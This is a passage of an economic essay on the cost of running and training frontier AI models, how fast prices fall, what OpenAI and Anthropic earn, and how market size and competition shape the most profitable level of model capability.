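### The cost of using the best models

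The philosopher Toby Ord pointed out in *Are the costs of AI agents also rising exponentially?* (2025) that METR's graphs leave out the cost of doing the work. Over the seven years the graphs covered, the number of parameters in a model (the values set during training) grew by a factor of 4,000, and the number of tokens a model generates for each task grew by a factor of about 100,000.

If a model used all its parameters for every token, those figures would mean 400 million times as much computing per task. The tasks became only a few thousand times longer, going from a few seconds of human work to a few hours. The 400 million is too high as an estimate of cost, because many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token and computing has become cheaper, but these corrections are unlikely to close so large a gap. Fogelson and colleagues also cite Ord's work as evidence that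 extra computing during use brings sharply diminishing returns on METR's tasks.

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) measured running costs by multiplying the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the price per token. The cost of running the benchmark on the best model available at the time rose by a factor of three to 18 each year, even though the price of a token was generally falling. In their example, if running costs fall tenfold but a 1% better score takes 100 times as much computing, the best score becomes ten times as expensive. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task when it ran its o3 model at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

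Rising spending explains more of the progress on some benchmarks than on others. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, performance at a fixed cost improved only about half as fast as performance overall. Holding cost fixed made much less difference on a mathematics benchmark and a software benchmark. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning helped most with mathematics and software, and that it doesn't directly make a model more expensive to run. Their estimates for the best models rest on only five to seven record-setting models per benchmark, so the wide range of three to 18 is itself uncertain.

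Some AI models now cost far more to use than others. In a test of AI agents that analyse data, *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) puts the average cost of a task at $8.46 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and about 5.5 cents with GLM, at October 2026 list prices, so one Astra run cost about as much as 150 GLM runs. Splitting the work among several agents raised the cost by a further 1.7 to four times, depending on the group of models.

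Developers can shift some of this cost from use to training by training a smaller model on more text. Each later use is then cheaper, which is worthwhile if they expect many users.

### The falling price of older capabilities

The best models have become more expensive to use, but the price of matching an older one has fallen sharply. Between November 2022 and October 2024, the price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold, from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens, according to Stanford AI Index figures reported in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*.

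Price per token can be misleading because newer models often use more tokens. Gundlach and colleagues therefore tracked the cost of reaching a particular benchmark score between April 2024 and November 2025, using only models that offered a better score or a lower cost than earlier ones. The cost fell by a factor of about 5.3 a year on GPQA Diamond (90% confidence interval 2.4 to 11.5) and about 11.7 a year on a mathematics benchmark. The estimate for a software benchmark was 4.7, but it rested on only 13 data points, and its interval of 0.7 to 32 is consistent with no fall in cost.

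To find out why costs fell, Gundlach and colleagues looked separately at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Competition should keep the price of these models close to the cost of running them, so a fall in price mostly reflects better technology. After removing the effect of cheaper chips, they estimated that better algorithms cut prices to about a third each year. Competition between sellers accounted for part of the remaining decline in the prices of other models.

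Epoch AI's *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) estimated an even faster fall in the cost of a given level of performance, 13-fold a year since 2023, averaged over five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) found that this was four times faster than the fall in the price of DNA sequencing and 18 times faster than the fall in the price of lithium batteries.

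The average combines fast declines in the cost of new capabilities with slower declines for older ones. The Hindustan Times reports that in Epoch's data the cost of matching a new record fell by about 66% a quarter at first and by 32% a quarter after two years. Over a full year, those rates would cut the cost by factors of about 75 and five. In *The Price of Progress*, the cost of reaching the highest range of science scores likewise fell by a factor of about 31 a year, compared with 1.7 for the lowest.

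Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a much slower decline. He estimated that the price per token across all models on sale, adjusted for capability, fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026 (95% interval: 10% to 59%), and did not fall at all in the last seven months. He also tried to estimate the price per completed task, which is more relevant to buyers, but could not establish whether it was rising or falling. His token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which he applied to earlier months. He withdrew a result for price per task that had appeared in an earlier version of the paper.

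Part of the disagreement comes from what the researchers measured. Gundlach et al. and Roodman tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score, while Zhu tracked the general level of list prices, including those of models that few careful buyers would choose. Zhu's data on price per task cover only 14 of the 87 models that set Epoch's lowest prices, so he can neither confirm nor refute the 13-fold figure.

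Zhu's results also show how much the lack of a unit matters. Six of the ten benchmarks behind his capability scale showed signs that some models might have seen the questions during training. When he removed those six, the ranking of the models hardly changed, but the distances between them did. In one version of his calculation, the estimated yearly fall in price shrank from 59% to 32%. In his preferred version it shrank from 40% to 29%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Two researchers could therefore agree on the ranking and still disagree by a factor of almost two on how fast AI is getting cheaper.

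### A barrier or a delay

Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI agreed with Ord that reinforcement learning uses a great deal of computation to run models, but argued that Ord had underestimated how quickly costs fall. This account comes from a blog summary of their exchange, gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026). If the cost of a given capability falls tenfold a year, a task that costs $50,000 today will cost $5,000 in one year and $500 in two.

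Ord and Denain can both be right, because Ord wrote about the cost of the newest capability and Denain about how that cost changes afterwards. On Denain's account, a high running cost delays an AI's use rather than preventing it permanently, and the length of the delay depends on which estimate of the price decline is correct. Suppose an AI can do a job but costs ten times what the job is worth. If costs fall by a factor of five to ten each year, buyers will wait 12 to 17 months. If they fall by 40% a year, the wait is four and a half years. Zhu's 40% figure probably overstates the wait for a buyer who always picks the cheapest suitable model, but the halt in early 2026 is a reason not to count on the faster rates.

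The falling price makes it harder for a developer to earn back what it spent on training. A new record is most valuable before anyone else can match it, and if the cost of matching it falls by two-thirds in the first three months, the developer has little time to charge a high price. The next training run also costs several times as much as the last. To recover that money, the developer must sell far more uses at the lower price or find buyers who will pay much more for the newest model than for one a few months old.

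## How much more will buyers pay for a more capable AI?

The commenter's second premise is that the price buyers will pay rises slowly as AI improves, much as office rents rise slowly with height. The best AI could still be very valuable if this is true.

How much more buyers will pay for a more capable model depends on how demanding their tasks are. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026), which models how a profit-seeking developer would train large language models (LLMs), assumes that each potential buyer requires a minimum quality and pays nothing for a model below it. A better model meets more buyers' minimums, and the added demand lets the developer charge a higher price.

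Suppose 100 employers each have one task, all equally valuable. Sixty of the tasks need a model that can work for an hour, 30 need one that can work for eight hours, and ten need one that can work for a week. Extending the model's limit from one hour to eight adds 30 buyers, but extending it from eight hours to a week adds only ten, so the value of capability levels off. If instead ten tasks needed an hour, 30 needed eight hours and 60 needed a week, each step would add more buyers than the last. Only buyers' behaviour can show which case is closer to the truth.

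### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn

Anthropic had to publish its accounts in 2026 to sell shares to the public. Its revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, up from $11.56 billion in the second. Revenue grew 47% in the third quarter, after growing more than 140% in the second.

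OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is privately held, and most of its figures come from unnamed people. One told Bloomberg that third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, nearly 50% more than in the second quarter and almost three times as much as a year earlier (Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, 2026). OpenAI declined to comment. Others told the Wall Street Journal that the company's run rate, its recent revenue scaled up to a full year, was $50 billion at the end of November. That was about the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below the company's internal outlook (Wall Street Journal article in Hindustan Times, *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*, 2026).

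Run rates from unnamed sources deserve caution. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in late September that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion. OpenAI told investors the same month that its annualised revenue was about $50 billion, according to the Russian-language article *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026). The two figures may count different things. The same article reports that Anthropic counts all its sales through cloud partners as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of these sales, so the revenue gap between the two companies is probably smaller than it looks.

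Revenue has so far kept up with the cost of computing, which grows about fourfold a year at Anthropic and about threefold at OpenAI, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic's revenue in the year to September was about 13 times that of the previous year. Even the slower growth of the third quarter, if it continued for a year, would multiply revenue by 4.7. OpenAI's revenue has grown at about the same pace as its computing costs, so it would soon fall behind them during a long halt in growth like the one in October and November.

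### Demand for AI and demand for better AI

Revenue is price multiplied by use, so it can grow without anyone paying more for a better model. For example, an office that first bought a chatbot in 2026 might have been content with one from 2024. Some revenue also has little to do with capability. Advertisers pay OpenAI for the attention of ChatGPT's users, most of whom pay nothing. Gupta reports in *OpenAI’s annualised revenue stalls at $50 billion despite GPT-6.2 launch* that OpenAI's advertising sales reached an annualised $3 billion on one day in late November, according to its finance chief, Sarah Friar.

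Part of Anthropic's growth may reflect new data centres rather than new demand. The company told investors that its customers want more than its computers can provide, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026).

Spending by existing customers is better evidence because they already had AI. Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900%, so customers from a year earlier now spend about nine times as much. But they may be using AI for more tasks rather than paying more for each.

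Anthropic also disclosed that models released in the previous six months brought in over 80% of its third-quarter revenue, a figure quoted in OnlyCFO's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026). Its customers clearly abandon old models quickly, but new models are often cheaper to use. According to Anthropic, a task costs about 40% less with Claude Opus 5.5 than with Opus 5, because the newer model is lower-priced and more efficient. When a new model is both better and cheaper, we can learn very little from customers' switching about what the improvement alone is worth to them.

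OpenAI's run rate had risen 35% partway through the third quarter, helped by the July launch of GPT-5.6, according to an article quoted by Willison (2026). Sales surged again after GPT-6 appeared in September, but did not jump immediately after the 17 November release of GPT-6.2, which users received less warmly. Anthropic's growth slowed during what Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls "a rough patch in terms of relative practical model quality".

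If spending follows quality this closely, buyers do care about capability. But the launches don't isolate the effect of quality, because OpenAI was cutting prices at the same time. By the end of November, GPT-6.2 had also been on sale for only two weeks, and for part of that time OpenAI mistakenly undercharged most users.

A launch can also move customers from one company to another without enlarging the market. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) uses data from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to hundreds of models. It found that some new models mainly attracted new users, while others took use from rivals. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both grew by nearly half, so OpenAI's recovery did not come simply from taking business from Anthropic.

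### What buyers choose when a cheaper model is available

The best models cost much more than the next best. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, five times as much as its Sonnet 5, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026). *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found that between 2020 and 2026, token prices halved every 1.1 years in the cheapest tier and every 1.55 years in the middle tier. Flagship prices followed no clear trend, because models that reason at length cost on average 31.5 times as much as those that don't.

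Many buyers decline to pay for the top tier. Ramp, a company that issues business credit cards, tracks AI spending by about 70,000 companies. In July 2026, 28% of their spending on Anthropic's models went to Opus 4.8, and a model from the top tier, Fable, came third, behind Sonnet 4.6 at 8.3%. Fable's share of use must have been smaller than its share of spending, since each token costs more. Willison thinks Fable's price has made it less popular.

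Consumers are more reluctant. About 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, or 8.5% of those who use it each week, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). For the rest, the advantages of a paid plan are worth less than its price. Business users of Claude who don't write code spend an average of less than $75 a month each, according to Rijo's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (2026). That is a tiny fraction of an office worker's pay and suggests that the high spending is concentrated in software.

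On the other hand, buyers don't always choose the cheapest model that works. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) examines use on OpenRouter and Microsoft's Azure cloud. Open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed models with the same measured intelligence. Yet their share of tokens stayed below 30%, according to a passage that whoisnnamdi quotes in *Tokens Aren't Fungible*.

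The same researchers found that buyers responded to falling prices by switching to more intelligent models. The median score on their intelligence scale, weighted by tokens used, rose from 0.30 in January 2025 to 0.44 at the end of the year, as quoted in asator's *LLMs werden radikal billiger*. The average price buyers paid per token stayed roughly flat even as the price of a given level of intelligence fell, according to a talk abstract in Bay Area Science's *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*.

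These buyers could have saved money by keeping their old models. They spent the savings on better models instead, which is the most direct sign that they valued further capability. But they upgraded at a constant price per token, so the data do not show that they would have paid more per token.

### Why pay for a four-month lead?

Open-weight models now match the best closed models after about four months. A buyer who can wait that long could save most of the cost, which raises the question of why buyers are willing to pay for the newest closed model.

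Buyers pay for a model's failed attempts as well as its successful ones. A model that completes a task with probability p needs 1/p attempts on average. Three attempts at a quarter of the price cost 25% less than one attempt at full price. PitchBook's *Anthropic is winning on value not price* (2026) nevertheless argues that a model at a quarter of the price is no cheaper if it needs three tries. That argument works only if failures add other expenses, such as paying someone to check the results.

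For example, suppose that one model costs $4 per attempt and always succeeds, while another costs $1 and succeeds a third of the time. The cheap model needs three attempts on average, so it costs $3 per completed task. If an employee who earns $60 an hour spends a minute checking each attempt, checking adds $1 to the cost of the expensive model and $3 to the cost of the cheap one, for totals of $5 and $6. PitchBook adds that a model that misreads a task tends to misread it again, so the cheap model may need more than three attempts on average.

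This gives employers a reason to pay for capability even when tokens become very cheap, because the employee's time does not become cheaper too. It also limits what they will pay. In the example, no employer should pay more than $5 for the better model's attempt, since at that price both options cost $6 in total.

Buyers may also be paying for something other than capability. Demirer and colleagues conclude that closed models differ from open ones in ways that intelligence scores don't capture. Benchmarks may miss real differences in quality, but customers may also value security, support or a familiar product. Most firms in the study concentrated their use on a single model. According to Epoch AI, China's six leading AI companies, several of which release open-weight models, together earn only about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do. If trust explains much of that gap, the gap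 is weak evidence of how much buyers would pay for a more capable model, and a developer could keep its customers without building one.

### Do price cuts raise spending?

The price elasticity of demand is the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. A price cut raises total spending if the elasticity is above one, because the extra use more than makes up for the lower price, and reduces it if the elasticity is below one. With a constant elasticity of e, halving the price multiplies use by 2^e and total spending by 2^(e−1).

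| Elasticity | Change in use when the price halves | Change in total spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | +4% | −48% |
| 1 | +100% | none |
| 1.1 | +114% | +7% |
| 2 | +300% | +100% |

Demirer and colleagues estimate that the short-run price elasticity of demand for language models is just above one, though they describe the estimate as preliminary. At that elasticity, price cuts would raise total spending only slightly. They see limited scope for a Jevons effect, named after the nineteenth-century economist who argued that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's total use of coal.

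*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, reports a much lower figure, an elasticity of about 0.06. Across the models on the platform, a 10% lower price goes with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. The study compares different models, and the expensive ones are usually better, which hides much of the effect of price. The figure is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if one model's price fell. But closed models combine high prices with heavy use, which shows that many customers will pay for an expensive model they trust.

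Buyers can spend more and still leave the developer with less profit, because the extra use costs money to serve. Tom's Hardware estimates that in the first half of 2026, Anthropic kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying to run its models for customers. Suppose it halved its prices and the elasticity was 1.1. For every $100 of earlier revenue it would now receive $107, but its running costs would rise from $15 to $32, leaving $75 instead of $85. If running costs per token also halved, it would keep $91. An elasticity just above one helps to pay for the next model only when running costs fall along with prices.

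Buyers may respond more strongly to lower prices over several years, since companies need time to find new uses for AI and build products around them. In a later version of the paper, Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis estimate that the price of intelligence fell roughly a thousandfold. Total spending still grew enormously. Some of that growth must have come from better models and greater familiarity with AI rather than lower prices, but it would be hard to explain if buyers had already had nearly all the AI they wanted.

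### When is a task worth automating?

How much a buyer will pay for AI also depends on what the task costs now. Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) tested this for computer vision, the use of AI to interpret images, in *Beyond AI Exposure*. For tasks that AI could in principle do, they asked people familiar with the work how accurate a system would need to be. They then estimated the cost of building and running such a system and compared it with the wages employers paid for the task. Only 23% of the wages for these tasks went to work that was worth automating.

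One example is a bakery with five bakers who each earn $48,000 a year and spend about 6% of their time checking the quality of ingredients. A camera and a trained model could do the checking, but they would save at most about $14,000 a year, far less than a custom system would cost. The technology already existed, so the limit on its use was economic.

Much of that cost came from building a system for one job. General-purpose models now accept photographs and charge by use, which removes most of the cost of building one. If a photograph takes up 1,500 tokens, Sonnet 5 can examine 1,000 photographs a day for about $3, or $1,100 a year. The 23% figure therefore no longer reflects what is affordable, at least for tasks a general model does accurately enough.

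The bakery might still decline. It needs cameras and someone to remove the bad ingredients, and 6% of five people's time is less than a third of a job. To save any money, the owner must cut hours or find the bakers something else to do. A more capable model would not help with any of this. Once a mid-range model can recognise spoiled flour, a better one is worth nothing extra to the bakery, as the commenter's premise implies. A better model could be worth more to buyers whose tasks are still beyond the best models, and a developer deciding whether to train a larger one has to estimate how much those buyers would pay.

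### Weak returns and slow adoption

Employers will not keep paying more for AI if it earns them nothing. The share of United States firms using AI, measured by the same Census Bureau question, rose from 18% to 22% in eight months (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*, 2026; Alex Tabarrok, *AI and Employment*, 2026). At that pace, half of firms would be using it in almost five years. Big companies have moved faster. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect of AI on operating profit stayed at 37%.

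Software should be the strongest case for paying more, since programmers are among the heaviest users of AI. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). A company that buys AI by the token pays for the extra activity even if it doesn't lead to software that customers will pay for. OnlyCFO, a corporate finance newsletter, doubts that most of Anthropic's customers are seeing faster revenue growth or lower costs to match their AI bills, though it offers no data.

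The usual reply is that adoption lags behind capability. A firm has to reorganise work around a new tool before the tool raises profits, and today's models are too new for the results to show. *To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) reviews why organisations abandon AI projects. Some projects failed because the model performed too poorly, but others were hard to fit into existing systems, cost too much to maintain or attracted few users in trials. Time and cheaper models could solve many of these problems.

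The flat 37% is compatible with this reply, because firms that have only just begun to use AI hold down the share that report a benefit. It is also compatible with AI never being profitable for a large group of firms. If adoption merely lags, the firms that started earliest should increasingly report profits and keep raising their spending, but if returns are poor, they should be the first to cut back. Anthropic's retention figure is so far consistent with a lag, but it measures what customers spend, not what they gain.

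Slow adoption also weakens the business case for developing the next model, at least for a while. A firm that hasn't found a use for today's models has little reason to pay for better ones, so a developer must recover the cost of each advance mainly from customers who already use AI heavily. Anthropic, for example, gets about a quarter of its revenue from its five largest customers.

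## What changes when one AI system serves millions of users?

A trained AI model is a file, so once a developer has paid to produce it, the developer can copy it onto as many computers as customers need and sell it for many kinds of work. A bakery that could save at most $14,000 a year can't pay for a system of its own, but a developer that sells one model to a million small businesses can divide the training cost among them. A floor of an office tower, by contrast, earns rent only from the tenants who occupy it, and a company that wants the same space elsewhere must pay for another floor. The commenter's argument leaves out this difference, which is the most serious objection to the comparison with skyscrapers.

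Economists call a good non-rival when one person's use of it leaves no less for anyone else. A recipe is non-rival, unlike a meal. In 1990 Paul Romer built a theory of economic growth on this property. An idea costs the same to discover whether ten people use it or ten million, so the reward for discovering it grows with the number of users, provided the discoverer can charge them. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) applies Romer's terms to AI and treats the capability of a general-purpose model as "non-rival but partially excludable". A developer can charge for access to its model but can't stop competitors from building similar ones.

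An architect's drawings are non-rival too, but they make up a small part of a tower's cost, and anyone who reuses them must still buy the land, steel and lifts. AI developers spend a much larger share of their money on the part they can copy. In 2025 Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on computing for research and training and $2.7 billion on running its models for customers, according to figures that Epoch AI took from press reports. The commenter's cheap alternative, having children, lacks this advantage because every child has to be taught from scratch, so a country pays to educate each doctor separately.

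### Why a bigger market supports a better product

A sunk cost is money that a firm can't get back if it leaves the market. In *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), the economist John Sutton argued that the effect of market size depends on whether firms choose how large this cost is. If every producer needs a factory of about the same size, a market twice as large has room for more producers. But if firms can attract customers by spending more on research or advertising, a larger market makes it worthwhile to spend more, and the extra revenue pays for higher quality or stronger brands rather than supporting more firms. Sutton called these costs endogenous because firms choose them, and tested the idea on food and drink industries in six countries.

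The cost of training an AI model fits his description, since a developer decides how much to spend and buyers care about the result. In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) divide the costs of a general-purpose model into a large fixed cost for the initial training, a smaller fixed cost for adapting the model to each area of application, and a low running cost. A developer can spread the initial cost over many users and industries because the same model can edit text, plan holidays and find errors in code. An earlier version of the paper, *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, suggests that the potential market may ultimately be the entire economy.

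Korinek and Vipra argue that as the best models cost more to train, a market of a given size can support fewer developers, which pushes the industry towards monopoly. But better models should also enlarge the market, and Korinek and Vipra are unsure whether costs or expected profits will rise faster. Whichever rises faster, Sutton's theory implies that a larger market will pay for better models.

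### The best capability for N users

Suppose that a developer serves N users and collects b × q^ω from each of them over the life of a model, where q is the model's capability and b is what a user pays when q is 1. Training costs k × q^β, where k is the cost of a model with a capability of 1. The elasticities ω and β show how steeply the payment and the training cost rise with capability. If running the model costs nothing, the developer's profit is

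N × b × q^ω − k × q^β

Profit is highest where a little more capability adds as much income as cost, which happens at

q* = (N × b × ω / (k × β))^(1/(β−ω))

As with buildings, there is a best level only if cost rises faster with capability than income does, so β must exceed ω. But the best capability also depends on N, the number of users, which has no counterpart in the formula for the best height of a building. A developer who wants to house twice as many tenants at the same height must pay for twice as much floor space, while an AI developer who gains twice as many users pays for training only once, so the best capability rises.

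For example, suppose a model with a capability of 1 costs $1 billion to train and each user pays $40 for it (b = $40). Suppose also that doubling capability quadruples the training cost (β = 2) and raises what each user pays by 41% (ω = 0.5). These figures are invented, though the fourfold increase in cost is close to the 4.7-fold increase in computing needed to double the time horizon at the seven-month pace without better algorithms. With 100 million users, the $1 billion model is the most profitable and brings in $4 billion. With 800 million users, the most profitable model is four times as capable, costs $16 billion to train and brings in $64 billion.

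In both cases, the developer spends a quarter of its income on training. This share is always ω/β at the best capability, regardless of the number of users. A developer whose income is growing can therefore keep raising its training budget in proportion, even though each user pays only slightly more for a better model.

N includes only people who would pay more for the next improvement, so the market for improving a product with a billion users can be much smaller than a billion people.

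### The cost that copying does not spread

The file that holds a model is non-rival, but the chips that run it are not. A chip that is answering one user's question can't answer another's at the same moment. Let m(q) be the cost of serving one user over the life of a model with capability q, and v(q) what that user pays. Profit becomes

N × (v(q) − m(q)) − T(q)

where T(q) is the training cost. If a prime marks the change caused by a small increase in capability, the best capability satisfies

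v′(q) − m′(q) = T′(q) / N

As N grows, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero because more users share the extra training cost. The left-hand side does not depend on N. With an unlimited number of users, the developer would stop improving the system where v′(q) = m′(q), when a further improvement would raise the cost of serving each user by as much as it raises what that user pays.

Scale therefore removes the limit set by training cost but not the one set by running cost. In this respect AI is again like a building, because each additional unit of service has to cover its own cost. Suppose that serving each user of the $1 billion model costs $10 and that this cost rises in proportion to capability. The table compares the best capability with and without this serving cost, keeping the other figures from the example.

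| Users | Best capability if running is free | Best capability with running costs | Training cost with running costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.22 | 0.18 | $34 million |
| 100 million | 1.0 | 0.70 | $490 million |
| 1 billion | 4.6 | 2.0 | $4.1 billion |
| 10 billion | 21.5 | 3.5 | $12 billion |
| No limit | No limit | 4.0 | $16 billion |

The developer now needs 200 million users, instead of 100 million, before the $1 billion model is its best choice. If running the model were free, going from one billion users to ten billion, some of them perhaps software agents, would make the best model nearly five times as capable. With running costs, it would be only about 70% more capable.

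Halving the running cost in this example would raise the final limit from 4 to 16. A developer with a very large market therefore has more to gain from cutting running costs than from cutting training costs. If running cost rose more slowly with capability than users' payments did, there would be no final limit.

Extra reasoning has helped recent models improve, but it adds to the cost of serving every user. A larger market therefore does little to make it affordable, except by giving developers a stronger incentive to spend longer training smaller models, which cost less to run.

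### How fast should training spending grow?

In *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, Sophie Hao and William Merrill asked how much a profit-seeking developer should spend on training. They treat the developer as a monopolist that chooses the model's size, the amount of training text and the number of tokens to sell. Quality is roughly the inverse of the reducible loss, so doubling quality means halving that loss, which requires a model about ten times as large and about ten times as much text. A larger model also costs more per token to run.

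Hao and Merrill use a number, γ (gamma), to describe how the minimum quality buyers require varies across the market. If γ is −1, the highest price buyers will pay rises roughly in proportion to quality. If γ is 0, it rises by the same dollar amount every time quality doubles. Higher values mean demand levels off even sooner. They assume γ can't be below −1 and regard 0 as a reasonable default, though with a lot of uncertainty.

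Their main result is that cheaper computing should lead a developer to train larger models on more text, and usually to spend more on training in total. They calculated upper bounds on how fast this spending can grow and still be the most profitable choice. They used Epoch AI's estimates that each year a dollar buys 1.37 times as much computing and algorithms become three times as efficient. The table gives their bounds as yearly growth factors.

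| How the price buyers will pay rises with quality | Computing keeps getting cheaper | Computing stops getting cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion (γ = −1) | 7.59 | 4.66 |
| By a fixed amount per doubling (γ = 0) | 4.11 | 3 |

Recalculating the first row from their formulas gives about 8.6 and 4.8, but this does not affect the comparisons that follow.

Hao and Merrill compare these bounds with the current fivefold yearly growth in computing used for training. They find this growth too fast if γ = 0 but acceptable if γ is near −1, and the threshold is about −0.77. If computing stops getting cheaper, fivefold growth exceeds even their most permissive bound. The computer scientist Tim Dettmers expects hardware progress to stall like this, and Hao and Merrill agree that current growth would then be too fast to maximise profit.

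However, the fivefold growth is in the number of operations, while the bounds apply to dollars. Epoch AI estimates that training costs in dollars have grown only about 3.5-fold a year. That is below the bound of 4.11, so the current pace passes the test even for γ = 0.

Passing the test proves little, because an upper bound can be far above the most profitable amount, and Hao and Merrill expect that others could tighten theirs. Solving their model directly, with running costs small compared with income, gives a stricter result. The most profitable training budget grows about 5.5-fold a year if γ = −1, but if γ = 0 it eventually grows by only a roughly fixed number of dollars each year. Spending that grows 3.5-fold a year is the most profitable choice only if γ is about −0.8, where doubling a model's quality raises the price buyers will pay by about 74%. The effects of correcting the units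 and tightening the bound nearly cancel out, so the dividing line stays about where Hao and Merrill put it.

### Which assumptions matter most?

All these growth rates include market growth from better models but omit the growth that comes as people discover uses for existing ones. If some of Anthropic's and OpenAI's recent revenue growth comes from new users who would pay for better models, N is rising, and rapidly increasing training budgets can be profitable even when the price per user barely changes.

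How quality is measured also matters, because the same fall in loss helps some buyers far more than others. Hao and Merrill acknowledge that anyone who expects AI to be unusually transformative might set γ below −1. In their model, the economic limit disappears if halving the loss makes buyers willing to pay more than about ten times as much, because income then grows faster with model size than training cost does. No one has measured such a relationship, so this is only a possibility.

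In *Three Observations* (2025), Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made the stronger claim that the social and economic value of steadily increasing intelligence grows faster than exponentially. He therefore saw no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop soon. Hao and Merrill point out that Altman has a stake in this view and that his claim about value isn't well defined. But their model allows spending to grow exponentially as long as hardware or algorithms keep improving and developers don't run out of data.

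Hao and Merrill's result is much less favourable if data is scarce. A fixed amount of text suits a model of a particular size, so cheaper computing reduces the cost of training that model but gives the developer no reason to train a bigger one. If a dollar bought 1.37 times as much each year, the best training budget would fall by about 27% a year. For spending to grow at its current pace, the supply of useful text would have to more than double every year. Reinforcement learning weakens this constraint because it depends less on text, but their model leaves it out. The model also leaves out the possibility that better AI speeds up AI research, which would make further improvements cheaper.

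### What happens when rivals share the market?

Hao and Merrill model a monopolist, but real developers share the market. *Power Couple?* (2026), a study of AI growth and energy investment, finds that sharing a market reduces each developer's return from greater capability. In the earlier example without running costs, a single developer with 800 million users would choose a capability of 4. If two developers each served half of those users, each would choose 2.5, and together they would spend nearly $13 billion training two similar models. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) finds that use is becoming more widely spread among developers, so each developer's N may grow more slowly than the whole market.

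Rivals also force prices down. When two sellers offer the same product, each can win customers by charging slightly less, until the price just covers the cost of serving one more customer. Economists call this Bertrand competition. A price that low would leave nothing to pay for training. Korinek and Vipra thought the AI market was close to this point in November 2024, when 16 developers had models better than the original GPT-4 and many observers believed that the leading companies' prices barely covered their running costs. Users had only a 55% chance of preferring an answer from the best model at the time, one of OpenAI's, to an answer from Google's best model.

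A leader in such a market can charge only for its advantage over rivals. Suppose the $1 billion model has a rival with a capability of 0.8, sold at the cost of running it. A user would pay $40 for the better model if there were no alternative, but will pay only about $4.20 more than the rival's price. With 100 million users, the leader earns about $420 million, which doesn't cover the $1 billion spent on training.

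Each user will still pay the full value of any extra advantage, so the rival does not change what a further improvement is worth. The leader's best capability therefore stays at 1, but the leader loses money even there. Price competition mainly acts by driving developers out of the market. The survivors can then raise their prices and serve more users each, which is how high fixed costs lead to a small number of firms in Sutton's theory.

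In 2026, Anthropic kept an estimated 85 cents of each dollar after running its models for customers, so its prices, at least, do not look like Bertrand competition, in which rivals undercut each other until price falls to marginal cost. New developers can still enter the market. Elon Musk's company xAI had one of the three highest-rated models within 17 months of its founding, according to Korinek and Vipra, who took this as a sign that the market is open to anyone willing to spend enough.

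### How long does a model earn money?

A developer has to recover the cost of a model before something better replaces it. GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities for about a year, and the next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that after Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, the lead changed 17 times, and a model typically held it for about seven weeks.

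If a model stopped earning money as soon as it lost the lead, its earning life might fall from a year to seven weeks. In the example without running costs, that would divide its income by more than seven, lower the best capability by nearly three-quarters, and cut the best training budget by more than 90%.

Losing the lead in an index does not end a model's sales, though, and many changes in the lead are too small to be certain. In one edition of Epoch AI's table, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 and Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0, with margins of error of several points. A capability takes longer to become cheap and widely available than a model takes to lose the lead. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by less than four. *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, also from Epoch AI, found that the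 best open models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip lagged the frontier by a year or less. If the earning life is four months instead of a year, the best capability in the example falls by about half.

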